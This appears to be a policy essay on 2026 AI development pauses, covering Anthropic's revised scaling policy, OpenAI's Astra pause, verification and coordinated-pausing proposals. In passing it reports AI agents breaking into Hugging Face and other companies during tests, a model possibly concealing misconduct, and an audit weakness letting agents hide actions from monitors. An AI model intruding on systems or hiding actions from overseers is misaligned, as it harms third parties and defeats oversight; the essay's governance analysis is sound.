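Relying on incidents is also risky because developers may learn of them late. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. In September, Google reported that Gemini had hacked into three companies during a security test in May. According to KTVU, Google reported this after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*. If a model concealed its misconduct well, developers might not learn of any incident until the model had done serious damage.

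### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 removed this commitment. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

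Under the new condition, a company must stop only if it has a lead. A leading company has time to be careful, but if two companies are level, neither is obliged to stop. A pause is therefore least likely when companies are closest together, which is also when each has the most reason to rush its tests and when a pause would do the most to relieve that pressure.

In June, Anthropic offered to slow down if its rivals verifiably did so too. Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse. Anthropic's postponement in November did not depend on rivals, so the company has done more than its policy required at least once, when its lead over other American developers was at most a few months.

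The postponement is evidence against the claim that companies will never stop alone, but it does not replace the old pledge. A written commitment lets employees, investors and outside evaluators see when a stop is due and object if the company does not make it. When a company postpones voluntarily, it chooses when to stop, for how long, and under what conditions to start again. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's postponement lasts until the company is satisfied, by criteria it sets itself.

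OpenAI's August pause suggests that a rule written in advance can delay some of a company's work and change the conditions under which it continues. The Preparedness Framework already defined the "Critical" level before evidence about Astra arrived, and OpenAI applied its strictest controls because the model might have reached that level. It suspended a significant share of the work on Astra until it could move that work to more secure systems. But OpenAI began releasing Astra, with limits on its cybersecurity abilities, only 27 days after determining that the model might be "Critical".

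### What it costs to stop alone

Leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones, according to Mathur's account of an essay by Amodei. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead, but only between a ninth and a quarter of the American lead over China.

On these figures, competition from other American companies is a much stronger reason to keep stops short than competition from China. If all the American companies stopped together for six weeks, none would fall behind the others, and the United States would still be well ahead of China. This is the best economic argument for a common rule, and it holds without China's agreement as long as the stop is fairly short.

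A stop may also set a company back by less time than it lasts. Lifland, for example, estimates that Anthropic's postponement set it back only a few days. OpenAI halted reinforcement learning on its latest models for about 25 of the 72 days between 21 July and 1 October, but still launched a new flagship model, Astra, during that period. Some of Astra's training must have come earlier, so the launch does not show that the halts caused no delay.

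OpenAI maintains that the September pause significantly hurt its competitive position, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), although the company did not quantify the harm. Sales may not have suffered much, because OpenAI already had more customers than it could serve. Earlier that month, it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT tier because demand for Astra was straining its computing capacity, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). The pause probably set back OpenAI's research more than its sales.

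Investors did not appear to punish Anthropic either. Its shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning the postponement made headlines, eleven days after the company went public. Tech Trenches cautions that index funds had to buy the shares that day for an unrelated reason, so the rise cannot be used to measure what investors thought of the delay. Still, it is difficult to argue that they saw a six-week delay as a disaster.

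Rivals kept releasing models when one company paused. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's pause began. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, September 2026), the day before OpenAI resumed. More Gemini 4 models followed in October and November, after Anthropic had decided to postpone its next generation. The companies had surely planned these releases before they knew of any pause, so the dates are poor evidence that anyone meant to exploit one. But they do show that a company that paused alone could not count on the others to slow down.

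凤凰网 argues that a company that delays research in a global race is choosing to fall behind, and that this is why Amodei put the longer waiting period in a proposed law. Anthropic's conduct supports this reading, since it adopted a 14-day wait for itself but asked for 60 to 90 days if every company had to comply.

Employees can push a company to pause. OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns that led it to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company needs those researchers more than it needs any single release. Siddiqui reports that Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause alongside rival companies at a staff meeting in September, after resignations and widely shared warnings from former researchers. Managers who ignore researchers' concerns risk losing them to a competitor with a better reputation for safety. But this influence depends on staff knowing what their models are doing, and it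 may weaken as AI takes over more of their work.

### Opposition to a shared slowdown

Some employees inside the companies support preparing for a shared slowdown. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces a request from 1,224 employees for the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. The letter asked only for the means to slow down later, though some news reports described it as a call to slow down. People who disagree about the present danger can more easily sign this more limited request.

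Critics doubt that the companies are sincere about slowing down, or that rivals would ever agree to it. In June, Anthropic offered arms-control agreements on nuclear missiles as a loose model for an agreement on AI, and said it would bring governments, researchers and competitors together to discuss one. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, and named Elon Musk as someone who would never accept it. He also thought the evidence showed that AI was helpful to programmers, not that anything drastic was about to happen. When Amodei published his September essay, Musk wrote "Dario is right" on social media, but the post didn't commit his company to anything.

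Giansiracusa's objection is strongest against a plan that needs every company to volunteer, because a single refusal would be enough to make the others reconsider. The objection is weaker against a law, because a government does not need a company's consent. But American companies would still have to expect the government to pass and enforce the law.

Companies currently have little reason to expect an industry-wide slowdown. Axios' *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (September 2026) reports that the president rejected other restraints on the technology. Two weeks later he promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. Zuckerberg suggested that month that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. The analyst Ben Thompson, quoted in Tech Trenches, called Amodei's September proposal unrealistic and saw it as mostly a bid for political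 control of AI.

The White House has supported some oversight. On 29 September the president and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Amodei notes that it favours steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The accord would help outsiders find out what a company is doing, but it gives no one the power to make the company stop.

Anthropic's own lobbying has complicated its case. The draft bill that became public in October would have let only the Commerce Department ask for a model to be halted, and only with a federal judge's agreement. The danger had to be imminent and involve more than a billion dollars of damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. None of the incidents behind the 2026 stops appears to meet that test. Amodei's outline six weeks later would let an agency block a training run on a much broader finding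 of unacceptable risk. If Congress passes something closer to the draft, companies will still decide for themselves whether to stop in almost every case.

Some opponents think the companies are doing far too little. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory, and more than a hundred people protested against the company. These critics and the industry's defenders want opposite things, but both distrust a company that warns about its own product while continuing to sell it. A postponement that no outsider can confirm gives them more reason to be suspicious.

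### A start date that outsiders cannot check

When Anthropic announced that pretraining would begin in January instead of November, it claimed both that the run had not started and that the run would have started in November if the company had not decided to wait. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can check neither claim, because Anthropic is the only source for both dates.

It is hard to establish that a company would have started a training run sooner if not for safety concerns. Large projects often fall behind because chips arrive late, code fails, or an early experiment disappoints. A company whose run was going to be late anyway could call the delay a safety measure and get credit for it. Even an honest company may not know exactly when it would otherwise have started.

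Anthropic's account of the delay has some independent support. The prospectus it filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public, disclosed that it had chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier base model for more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties. Anthropic also filed the document before the original November start date, so it cannot have invented the delay after missing that date. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably postponed something, but objects that the company presented the same fact first as a business risk and then as an act of leadership.

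Anyone can see that a model is not on sale, but only someone inside the company can see whether researchers are using it. A halt to training should show up in a computing cluster's records, but thousands of busy chips could be running experiments, handling customers' requests or continuing the run that was supposed to have stopped. OpenAI announced its two-week halt on 18 August, after it had ended, so outsiders could not have checked it while it was in progress.

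Rival companies face the same uncertainty as the public. OpenAI says it often makes decisions about safety without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. A company that cannot tell whether its competitors have stopped has to assume that they may not have. Better verification would satisfy critics and also make it safer for each company to stop when the others did.

### Auditors and common rules

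Embedded evaluators could settle much of this if they had the full access that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised but not yet given. They could read the original plan for a run, see how the company had assigned its chips, and ask the engineers why the date had moved. They could also check whether staff kept using a model that the company claimed to have withdrawn.

Outside reviewers have already found weaknesses that the companies had missed. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, published the results of a pilot review at OpenAI that found several new weaknesses in the company's internal systems. According to The Straits Times, one would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified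 the repairs. When the results were published, OpenAI had been training its frontier models again for three weeks.

An auditor can report that a stop is real but cannot make it long enough. That would take a rule that applies to all companies. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in a country, or in the whole world, may build AI above a specified level of capability. A rule of this kind sets an earliest date, so an inspector only has to find out whether a company built such a model before then, and doesn't need to know when the company had originally planned to build it.

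The inspector would still need a reliable way to measure capability, and a company might exceed the limit before a test revealed it. Governments would also have to choose the limit. The AI Futures Project would prefer an international agreement, and in its earlier scenario, *AI 2040*, one came before any serious domestic regulation. It now thinks it may be good to start with rules inside the United States. American rules could come sooner, and they would address the rivalry that makes it hardest for companies to stop.

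*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes that each developer test its models for dangerous capabilities and pause certain kinds of research if one fails. The other developers would learn of the result and pause related work too. All of them would then study the danger and add safeguards, and work would resume only when it met set safety thresholds. The paper describes four versions of the scheme. In the first, pausing is entirely voluntary and depends on public pressure.

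Such a scheme could have been useful in 2026. Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May, two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. If Google had noticed and reported this immediately, other developers could have stopped similar tests until they had checked that their models could not reach the internet. Instead, Google disclosed the May break-in only after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed one of their own. Business Standard observes that companies still have no common standards of this kind, and that governments have not decided how they would enforce them.

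The scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* also covers the decision to resume, which the companies made by themselves in every case in 2026. Altman has said that the whole field will have to coordinate on safety standards and that OpenAI will act alone in the meantime. OpenAI chose both the day its September pause began and the standard it had to meet to end it. Under the scheme, it would have had to meet safety thresholds before resuming, and other developers might have paused related work until it did.
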